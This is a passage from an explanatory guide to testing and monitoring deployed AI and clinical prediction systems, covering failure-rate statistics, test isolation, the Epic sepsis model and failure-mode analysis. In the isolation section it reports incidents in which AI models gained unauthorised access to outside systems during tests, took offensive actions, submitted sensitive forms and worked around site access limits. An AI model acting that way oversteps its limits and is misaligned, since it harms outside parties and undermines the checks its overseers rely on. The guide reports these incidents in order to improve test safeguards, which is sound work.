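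IMDA advises setting thresholds before testing so that a team cannot adjust them to fit its scores. It still allows a team to relax a threshold afterwards with proper justification, such as having added another safeguard. That is sensible, but a team under pressure to launch can usually find a justification. Recording the original threshold and the reason for the change would at least let others judge whether the change was justified.

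### Three hundred tests without a failure

Passing a hard gate does not prove that the failure never happens. The calculation that showed how easily 100 leasing conversations can miss a rare failure also works in reverse. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean tests, set the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

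With no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

So even if all 300 tests pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the shop's assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month, that would be about 100 failures a month. The 30–50 prompts suggested for a narrow topic are enough to find common problems, but even if they all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 6–10%. The airport's 100 conversations per topic could miss a problem that affects one conversation in fifty.

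A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In the pilot report, Guardrails AI estimated that about 10,000 would be enough, and IMDA repeated the figure, but 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing such a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Asking thirty questions ten times each is less informative than asking 300 different questions, because an assistant that understands a question once will often understand it again. PRISM Eval's 27,000 prompts do not fit the rule either, since its software wrote new prompts in response to earlier replies. If the testers draw 300 cases only from difficult requests, the 1% limit applies only to those requests. The rate in ordinary use may well be lower, but the test does not measure it.

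The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the grader catches. If an LLM judge catches only 60% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean tests is about 1.7% instead of 1%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 60% estimate.

Suppose the shop finds one failure in 300 tests, fixes it and reruns the same 300 without a failure. The shop needs new test cases before it can claim the 1% limit, because it changed the assistant to pass the old ones.

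For the most serious failures, testing alone soon becomes impractical. The shop could instead have ordinary software block any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. Programmers can check such a rule directly, and it would stop the payment whatever the model did. The shop would still have to test that every refund is checked against the rule.

### Realistic tests that cannot reach real systems

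Testing a refund agent on the live payment system would be most realistic, but every mistake would move real money. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the agent's tools faithfully while isolating the test from live services. Both of the airport's testers did this by working on copies of AskMax.

These two aims conflict. A copied payment system might approve every refund instantly, while the real one is sometimes slow and sometimes rejects a valid card. An agent that did well on the copy might pay twice the first time the real one was slow. Connecting more real services would reduce this problem but give the agent more ways to do damage.

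Anthropic's experience shows that isolation can fail even at a leading AI company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described it as a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

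Correct instructions might not have been enough to prevent the damage. When Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, and thought it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

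A second group of cases involved more ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around an access limit. The company said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer, but a saved copy of a website may not change or break as the real one does.

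The shop should therefore use controls outside the model to isolate the test. It could block all network connections except those to the copied systems, use passwords that do not work on the live systems, and send a harmless request to confirm that the test cannot reach the live systems. It could then make the copy more realistic by replaying delays and error messages recorded from the real payment system, after removing customers' details.

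The copy will still differ from the live system in some ways, so an employee should approve the first real refunds. If the live system returns an error that the copy never produced, the testers can add it to the copy.

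## A hospital sepsis alarm: checking performance after release

An AI system that passes its tests can still do badly in use, because the tests measured the wrong thing or because conditions have since changed. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction tools in US hospitals, was on the market for about three years before a large outside test raised doubts about it.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a statistical formula, not a language model. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

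### Testing the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
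| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, was 33% (843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) adds that if staff reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would do 109 assessments for each patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

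Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so the model identified one patient whose treatment was late for every 38 stays with an alert.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but sets off more false alarms. To compare models across all thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

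The model's AUC of 0.63 is a different measure from its accuracy, which is the share of stays it classified correctly. At a threshold of 6, its accuracy was 80%. A model that never raised an alarm would have been more accurate, at 93%, because only 7% of the patients had sepsis.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

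The 183 patients count in the model's favor if staff would have acted on the alerts. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at this one, and it could not have changed the AUC. The tested threshold, 6, was also the one Michigan used for its own inpatients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

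### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply in different ways. The researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

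Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Epic dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but is not trained to find the cases they miss. The Michigan researchers left out scores from after a clinician intervened.

The model may also have picked up doctors' suspicions from their orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and prescribes an antibiotic, the score can rise and trigger an alert about something the doctor already suspects. In a later Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when using only data from before patients received tests or treatment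 (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

The model's performance also varies between hospitals, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's, even with identical software. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

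### More alerts during the pandemic

Conditions can also change within one hospital. Changes in patients, medical practice or incoming data, known as drift, can make a model less accurate over time. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that alerts jumped across the 24 hospitals, even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients.

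The increase in alerts looks like drift, but the number of alerts cannot prove it. The patients who remained were probably sicker, and more than a quarter of those admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even if the model was as accurate as before, pausing the alerts may have been sensible because the extra ones could overwhelm nurses who were already short of time.

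### A second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that caught 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
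|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere it was tested. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

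Each hospital has to do its own test because a threshold that works at one hospital can miss too many cases at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most alerts are correct. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

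The last column also matters because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to be reliable that early. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of all cases.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, without tuning it locally or showing staff the scores. The study measured the model's accuracy in two ways.

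The usual evaluation method counts each hospital stay once. The researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But this method doesn't count a false alarm that went off two days before a patient developed sepsis.

The second way is to check the score every hour and see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. This figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, though the first may be more useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list. Wong and colleagues did a similar check with a 12-hour window and got a higher AUC of 0.75–0.85, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model.

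Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule together with the model.

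### When a successful alarm looks inaccurate

Once staff act on an alarm, its performance becomes harder to measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The alarm flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of those 60 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Early treatment prevents 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
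| Flagged, developed sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, did not | 140 | 170 |
| Not flagged, developed sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Alerts that seem correct | 30% | 15% |

The model has not changed, and 30 people have avoided sepsis, but both measures have fallen. A hospital that took this to mean the model had got worse might retrain or abandon it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect on a published hospital model and found that the model appeared worse the more often treatment followed an alert and the better the treatment worked.

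They propose adding the prevented cases back:

true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In the example, this gives 1 − 40 / (70 + 30) = 60%. It is hard to know that treatment prevented 30 cases. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients would mislead, because doctors tend to treat the sickest first. The hospital would have to adjust for every such difference between the two groups, and it cannot test whether it has succeeded. The method worked well in simulations, but it currently covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit an alarm that recalculates every 15 minutes.

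The hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This would give a clear answer, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on the tool. At Penda, a patient whose alerts were hidden died, which shows the risk. Tracking sepsis deaths is safer, but if they don't fall, the model may be poor or staff may be ignoring good alerts.

Ansari and colleagues point out that the sepsis rate among unflagged patients is unaffected, as long as the tool influences care only through its alerts. In both columns, 40 of the 800 unflagged patients developed sepsis. A hospital can monitor this 5% rate, though it will also rise if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients.

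A live alarm can also seem more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if someone has ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture to look for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the false alarm as a correct one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small because the sepsis rate at each site stayed close to its historical level and the old version had already been prompting orders.

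### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The same definition leaves out some of the worst failures. If neither the model nor the doctors notice a patient's sepsis, nobody orders the tests and treatment, so the patient isn't counted as a missed case. Only a clinician reading the records of patients who had no alert is likely to find such a case.

Other outcomes simply take longer to observe. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as checking a model built to predict 30-day survival against survival at five days. A drop in five-day performance is a warning, although the five-day and 30-day results can diverge if a treatment only delays deaths.

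Small numbers of cases cause delays too, as they did in checking the leasing company's LLM judge. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and the alarm catches 12, the true sensitivity could be from 39% to 78%. After six months at the same rate, the range is still about 51% to 68%, so a serious decline could go on for months before the hospital could distinguish it from bad luck.

### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

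US agencies have described these problems more than they have solved them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how hospitals and manufacturers measure AI devices in real use, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It acknowledged that most current testing uses old records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency said it was neither draft nor final guidance. Earlier FDA draft guidance had set out expectations for monitoring over a product's whole life, according to Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (2025).

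The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring. For a sepsis alarm, three of these would cover whether the predictions are still accurate, whether the scores arrive on time, and how nurses respond to them. The other three are security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

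Participants complained that they had no agreed standards, no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and no settled way to choose a baseline or decide how far performance may fall below it. Logs were often scattered across several computer systems. One participant said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers may have neglected them. The document lists problems for others to solve and contains no monitoring instructions for hospitals.

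### Failures that set off no warning

Two papers from 2026, both of which should be read with caution, argue that ordinary monitoring misses many failures in deployed AI systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in unnamed commercial systems and promotes Pandey's own framework for detecting them. In one case, a service that supplied customer profiles kept timing out. The software filled the gaps with stored or default values and logged no error, and the system approved requests it should have refused. Readers cannot verify this account, but the mechanism is plausible. A sepsis model could fail similarly if a broken connection to the laboratory made it treat missing results as normal.

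Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports that 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were "silent", meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. This figure doesn't show how common silent failures are, because the collection excludes every failure that nobody has discovered or made public. Another 14 incidents in the collection are composites, not real events. Bajaj is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper cites work by Pandey, who independently checked the labels. The paper also proposes a "failure budget", a maximum failure rate for each use, but its worked example for credit decisions miscalculates the share of the budget used as 50%, when its own formula gives 5%.

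### A monitoring plan for the alarm

A hospital can start from its list of failure modes and decide how it would notice each one.

| Failure mode | What to record | What prompts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses sepsis | Scores before each sepsis diagnosis; a clinician's review of random patients without alerts | The share caught falls below an agreed minimum |
| Too many false alarms | Flagged patients per ward each week | An unusual rise, or complaints from nurses |
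| Alerts come too late | Times of the alert, the first test and the first antibiotic | Most alerts follow the doctor's first order |
| Works from missing data | Which inputs were absent or out of date for each score | More scores than usual lack a blood count |
| Staff ignore alerts | Who opened each alert and what they did next | Response falls on one ward or shift |

The hospital also has to decide what counts as unusual. If the alarm normally flags 50 patients a week on a ward, chance alone will typically move that number by about √50, or 7. Factories commonly investigate anything more than three times this variation from the average, which here means more than 71 patients or fewer than 29. Hospital data is less regular, so the limits should come from the ward's own history where possible. Counting flagged patients is better than counting alerts, because one very sick patient can set off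 many alerts.

Some changes should lead to a new test before anybody sees a problem.

| Change | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The laboratory starts reporting a result in different units | Send sample results through the new connection and compare the scores |
| Patients or users | The hospital extends the alarm to a cancer ward | Measure accuracy and alert numbers on that ward's past records |
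| Model version | Epic supplies an update | Run it silently beside the old version and choose a new threshold |

The last row matters because the same score may mean different things in two versions of the model. Michigan used a threshold of 6 with the old model. With the new one, even a threshold of 14 flagged 17% of patients who did not have sepsis, so keeping the threshold at 6 would have flagged more of them.

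Someone must also have the authority to switch the alarm off. A committee that meets monthly would have been too slow for Michigan's nurses in April 2020. The hospital could let a named senior clinician on each shift pause the alerts and have a committee decide when to restart them. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as extra nursing checks of temperature, pulse and blood pressure, because switching off even a mediocre alarm removes some helpful alerts. At the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, care depended so much on the models that the researchers could not run both versions silently.

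After an incident, the hospital can turn the patient's record into a test case. Suppose the alarm missed a patient because the laboratory was slow to return a blood count. The test must give the software only the data it had at each 15-minute step, because the finished record includes the blood count and might produce an alert that was impossible at the time. The team would remove the patient's identity, add one variant in which the count arrives promptly and another in which a similar patient has no sepsis, and run all three cases on every new version. If the hospital cannot run Epic's software on stored records, it should ask for this in its contract.

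## How well failure analysis predicts real failures

The monitoring plan for the sepsis alarm began with a list of failure modes, as did many of the tests in earlier sections. Such a list is a prediction, and people can check it in several ways. They can ask another team to analyse the same system and compare the lists, watch the system in use to see whether the listed failures happen, or find out whether tests based on the list catch more problems than tests written without one. A list could do well on one check and badly on another. For instance, two teams might produce the same list because they overlooked the same failures.

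Some of the most direct evidence on agreement and accuracy comes from a study of antibiotics in English hospitals, which did not involve AI.

### Two teams, one process

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) divided 14 staff from two hospitals in the same NHS trust into two teams of seven. Both teams used FMEA to analyse how the hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team met four times for 90 minutes, so each analysis took about 42 hours of staff time.

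The teams drew similar maps of the process. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team found 34% of the failures on the other's list. Shebl reports the overlap as 17% because the two lists had 100 entries in total. This understates the agreement, since two identical lists would score only 50% by that measure.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If a team found 34% of the failures on the other list, it may have found about 34% of all the failures there were to find. The total would then be

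50 / 0.34 ≈ 147

The two lists together had 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. In practice, obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Teams with different expertise also overlap less, which makes it too high. The teams wrote at different levels of detail, so Shebl sometimes had to match one entry with two or three on the other list.

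These teams did have different expertise. One included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The other had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice. They also gave very different risk priority numbers to the failures they both found. (Shebl used ten-point scales, so the numbers could run from 1 to 1,000.)

| Failure on both lists | Team with the laboratory manager | Team with four pharmacists |
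|---|---|---|
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Staff identify the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the test results | 168 | 280 |

The pharmacists' team gave the shared failures nearly four times as many points in total as the other team did. The teams also ranked failures differently, which matters more than the difference in points. None of the five highest-scoring failures on one list was in the top five on the other. Even among the 17 shared failures, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order. A hospital that fixed only the top five would therefore have worked on different problems depending on which team it asked.

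This comparison involved only two teams, and Shebl explained the method to them at the first meeting, so experienced analysts might agree more. People also seem to agree more when they apply an existing list, as the reviewers in Geneva did, than when they write one. An organisation with the resources could have two teams work separately and then merge their lists.

### Comparing the lists with reported incidents

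Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. They found 52 reports about the two drugs and kept 22, excluding cases the teams had not analysed, such as those involving children. Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types the teams had listed. With so few reports, the true share could be from about 39% to 77%.

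Seven of the nine other incidents were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports. In the remaining two, a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. The 14 health professionals did not list missed doses, but both of their lists included possible causes, such as the drug being out of stock. One list also included a nurse giving the drug by the wrong route. More generous matching would therefore have raised the 59%. However, a hospital that tested only for the listed causes could still overlook a dose missed for another reason, such as the nurse being called away to an emergency.

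Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to comment on the lists. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, pointed out that the teams had left out allergy checks.

Incident reports are an incomplete standard because staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems included only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. In another study, reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. Reports can therefore reveal failures that a team missed, but the absence of a report doesn't show that a listed failure never happens.

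Under-reporting may also explain why the teams and the reports disagreed about frequency. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. If staff report 6% of incidents, a failure that happens every month produces

12 × 0.06 = 0.72

reports a year, or about one every 17 months. Both estimates could therefore describe the same failure. The disagreement about severity is harder to explain this way. Staff rated all the reported incidents as causing minor harm or none, whereas the teams gave most of the matching failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10. Someone who reports an incident can often see what happened to the patient, while a team imagining the same incident may assume the worst.

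Shebl also collected new data on monitoring failures from the laboratory and wards, which were a better check than the incident reports, though a small one. All the monitoring failures the teams had discussed occurred in practice. Shebl compared the teams' estimates with the measured frequency for five types of failure. The estimate was right for one type and too low for two. For the other two, the teams disagreed, and the measured frequency fell between their estimates. So the teams were not simply pessimistic, though the incident reports alone would suggest they were.

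Some of the listed failures disappeared during the study because the laboratory changed how it worked, so even an accurate list can go out of date.

Shebl and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not set safety priorities from FMEA alone, and suggest that teams consult audits and incident reports when they write their lists. Reading the trust's own reports would have alerted both teams to missed doses. A team building an AI product can likewise read complaints and traces from an earlier version or a similar product. It will then need later incidents to check its list, because it used the earlier ones to write it.

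### FMEA and STPA on the same AI product

The hospital teams used only FMEA. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. They analysed three stages of its development and use, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such software.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe actions from STPA |
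|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product to plan a video | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The two methods produced the same number of findings, but some of the findings differed. Both found that a filter for removing non-English text might also delete new English words. FMEA also found that the filter might delete words used mainly by particular social groups, which could leave the model unable to draw what artists from those groups described.

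STPA also revealed problems in how people work together. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its data-filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. STPA revealed missing feedback as well. In the setup Rismani and colleagues assumed, the product team adjusted the image model but never saw the results from the filter that checked the finished images.

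FMEA's contribution is harder to isolate. The analysts asked whether each filter could fail completely, work only partly or remove too much. This identified cases such as a filter that catches inappropriate requests in English but not in Arabic written with Latin letters. Rismani and colleagues praise FMEA's thoroughness in analysing processes, but do not list failures that FMEA found and STPA missed.

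One researcher led all six analyses, spending 10–12 hours on each, so ideas from one method could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the analyses as illustrations, not complete assessments.

Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. If a predicted failure, such as rules arriving too late, doesn't appear in that research, companies may have kept quiet about it, or it may never have caused any harm. They acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened yet. Their study therefore supports the claim that the two methods direct attention to different things more strongly than it supports the accuracy of either list.

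### When a language model drafts the analysis

An analysis can grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to explain them. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to write parts of the analysis. But when a model lists more hazards, they are not necessarily real, important and specific enough to test.

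*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brakes and to a system that manages electricity demand. The researchers compared ChatGPT's lists of unsafe actions with published analyses by human experts.

| How experts used ChatGPT | Result compared with the published analyses |
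|---|---|
| Asked for the whole analysis at once | Some new unsafe actions, but some of the experts' were missing |
| Asked for one step at a time without checking the answers | All of the experts' unsafe actions and some new ones |
| Asked for one step at a time and corrected each answer | All of the experts' unsafe actions and the best results overall |

Correcting each answer also took the most time and skill. Qi and colleagues did not give experts the same extra time without ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from a second human review.

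They also measured the number of unsafe actions ChatGPT identified correctly and the share of its answers that were correct, which did not always rise together. For 38 control actions in the electricity system, instructions written specifically for STPA raised the share of correct answers by about six percentage points compared with a general template, but produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers for each control action. A team with time to discard bad suggestions might prefer the general template. The experts counted an answer as correct if they found it accurate and useful, which is weaker evidence than seeing the failure happen.

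Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of a model's outputs were correct. In their own method, engineers identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, and give the diagram to GPT-4o, which writes 50 unsafe actions or scenarios at a time. An engineer then rejects entries that do not fit the system and adds any that are missing.

GPT-4o reportedly achieved high accuracy on an example from the *STPA Handbook*, but the handbook has been public since 2018, so the model may have seen the example in training. An entry in a failure analysis can also fit the system and still describe something that is very unlikely to happen.

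*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the July 2026 study that applied STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool, also compared five models in that tool on emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The tool makes every model cover all four kinds of unsafe action for each control action, so drawing a more detailed diagram gives a model more entries to fill in. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so it is unclear whether the longer lists included more of the important dangers.

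A longer analysis can also appear more complete than it is. When the tool analysed itself, the researchers searched the resulting text for signs of eight rules, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. From a 66-word description of itself, the tool produced 60 unsafe actions, and the text matched four rules. From a 490-word description of the same components, it produced 80, and the text matched all eight. The search had more text in which to find a match, and the longer description also mentioned more of the features that the rules covered.

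In an early run, the tool matched far more rules with the fullest set of instructions. When the researchers repeated the comparison with fixed settings, the tool matched the most rules with no special instructions. A team that compares two sets of instructions should therefore run each several times before choosing one.

Instructions did help in another test, which used 20 requests designed to tempt the tool into mistakes such as inventing a source. Adding 21 rules about how to conduct an analysis raised the tool's average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. This is evidence that the tool answered more carefully, but not that it listed hazards more completely.

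### Blind spots shared with the product

A language model may also overlook the same things as the product it is analysing, especially if the product runs on the same model. Suppose a customer tells the electronics shop's assistant that she "got" her headphones last week. She bought them three weeks ago and they arrived last week, but the assistant assumes she bought them last week. If the shop counts the refund period from the purchase date, the assistant may promise her a refund she cannot have. A model that reads the message the same way is unlikely to list this failure or write a test for it, and as an LLM judge it might mark the reply correct.

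Qi and colleagues classify risks by whether human analysts and the language model can identify them. Each can fill some of the other's gaps, but a risk that neither can identify will be missing from their combined list. In the 2026 study, the researchers used their tool to analyse itself and compared the results with rules they had also derived by applying STPA to such tools. This comparison cannot reveal hazards that both analyses missed, so the study does not settle how serious the problem is.

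Using another company's model for the analysis might help, though models trained on similar text may have similar gaps. The shop's employees could also write their own list before reading the model's, so that its suggestions do not limit what they think of. They know which questions customers ask when a delivery is late, for example, and the model may not have that information.

### Whether the list leads to better tests

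None of these studies compared test sets written with and without a failure analysis. A team could write an accurate list of failure modes and still turn it into poor test cases. Another team might find the same failures by using the product for a week, without a formal analysis.

The study of legal research tools provides some indirect evidence, because the tools often failed on general questions as well as on the kinds that the researchers expected to cause errors. The researchers would have learned much less if they had tested only those kinds. However, they did not compare their questions with a set written without likely failures in mind.

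A controlled experiment could give a clearer answer. A company would keep one version of an assistant unchanged and recruit teams with similar experience. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would do FMEA or STPA and then write 300 test cases. The other half would write 300 cases without the analysis and could spend the remaining time using the assistant or reading traces. Both groups would work the same total hours, because otherwise any advantage might come from the additional 42 hours of work instead of the method.

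The researchers would also need to know which failures happen in live use. The assistant could draft replies to real requests for several months, with an employee checking each reply before sending it. Reviewers who had not seen the test sets would read a large random sample of the traces and investigate complaints. The main result would be the share of serious live failures that each team's test set had also exposed.

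Apart from emergencies, the company would have to wait until the end to fix anything. If it fixed the failures that the best test sets found immediately, those failures would not appear in live use, and the best test sets would seem to have predicted nothing.

The experiment would need many teams, because some people are much better at writing tests than others. Suppose ordinary test sets expose 50% of the serious failures on average, analysis raises this to 65%, and the results vary between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula gives

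teams per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 15)² ≈ 16

If every team spent 42 hours preparing, the 32 teams would use more than 1,300 hours before writing any tests.

Researchers could run a simpler version of the experiment in days instead of months by planting known faults in the assistant, such as an outdated returns policy or a filter that deletes phone numbers, and counting how many each test set exposed. However, they could plant only faults they had thought of, so they would learn little about failures that people tend to overlook, as the hospital teams overlooked missed doses.

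An organisation can collect weaker evidence from its own product. For each failure found after release, it could record whether the failure was on its original list and whether a test covered it. If most failures were missing from the list, the organisation should change how it looks for them. If most were listed but had no test, it should spend more time turning entries into test cases. If the system had passed tests for them, the organisation should check whether the cases were too easy or the grading too lenient.
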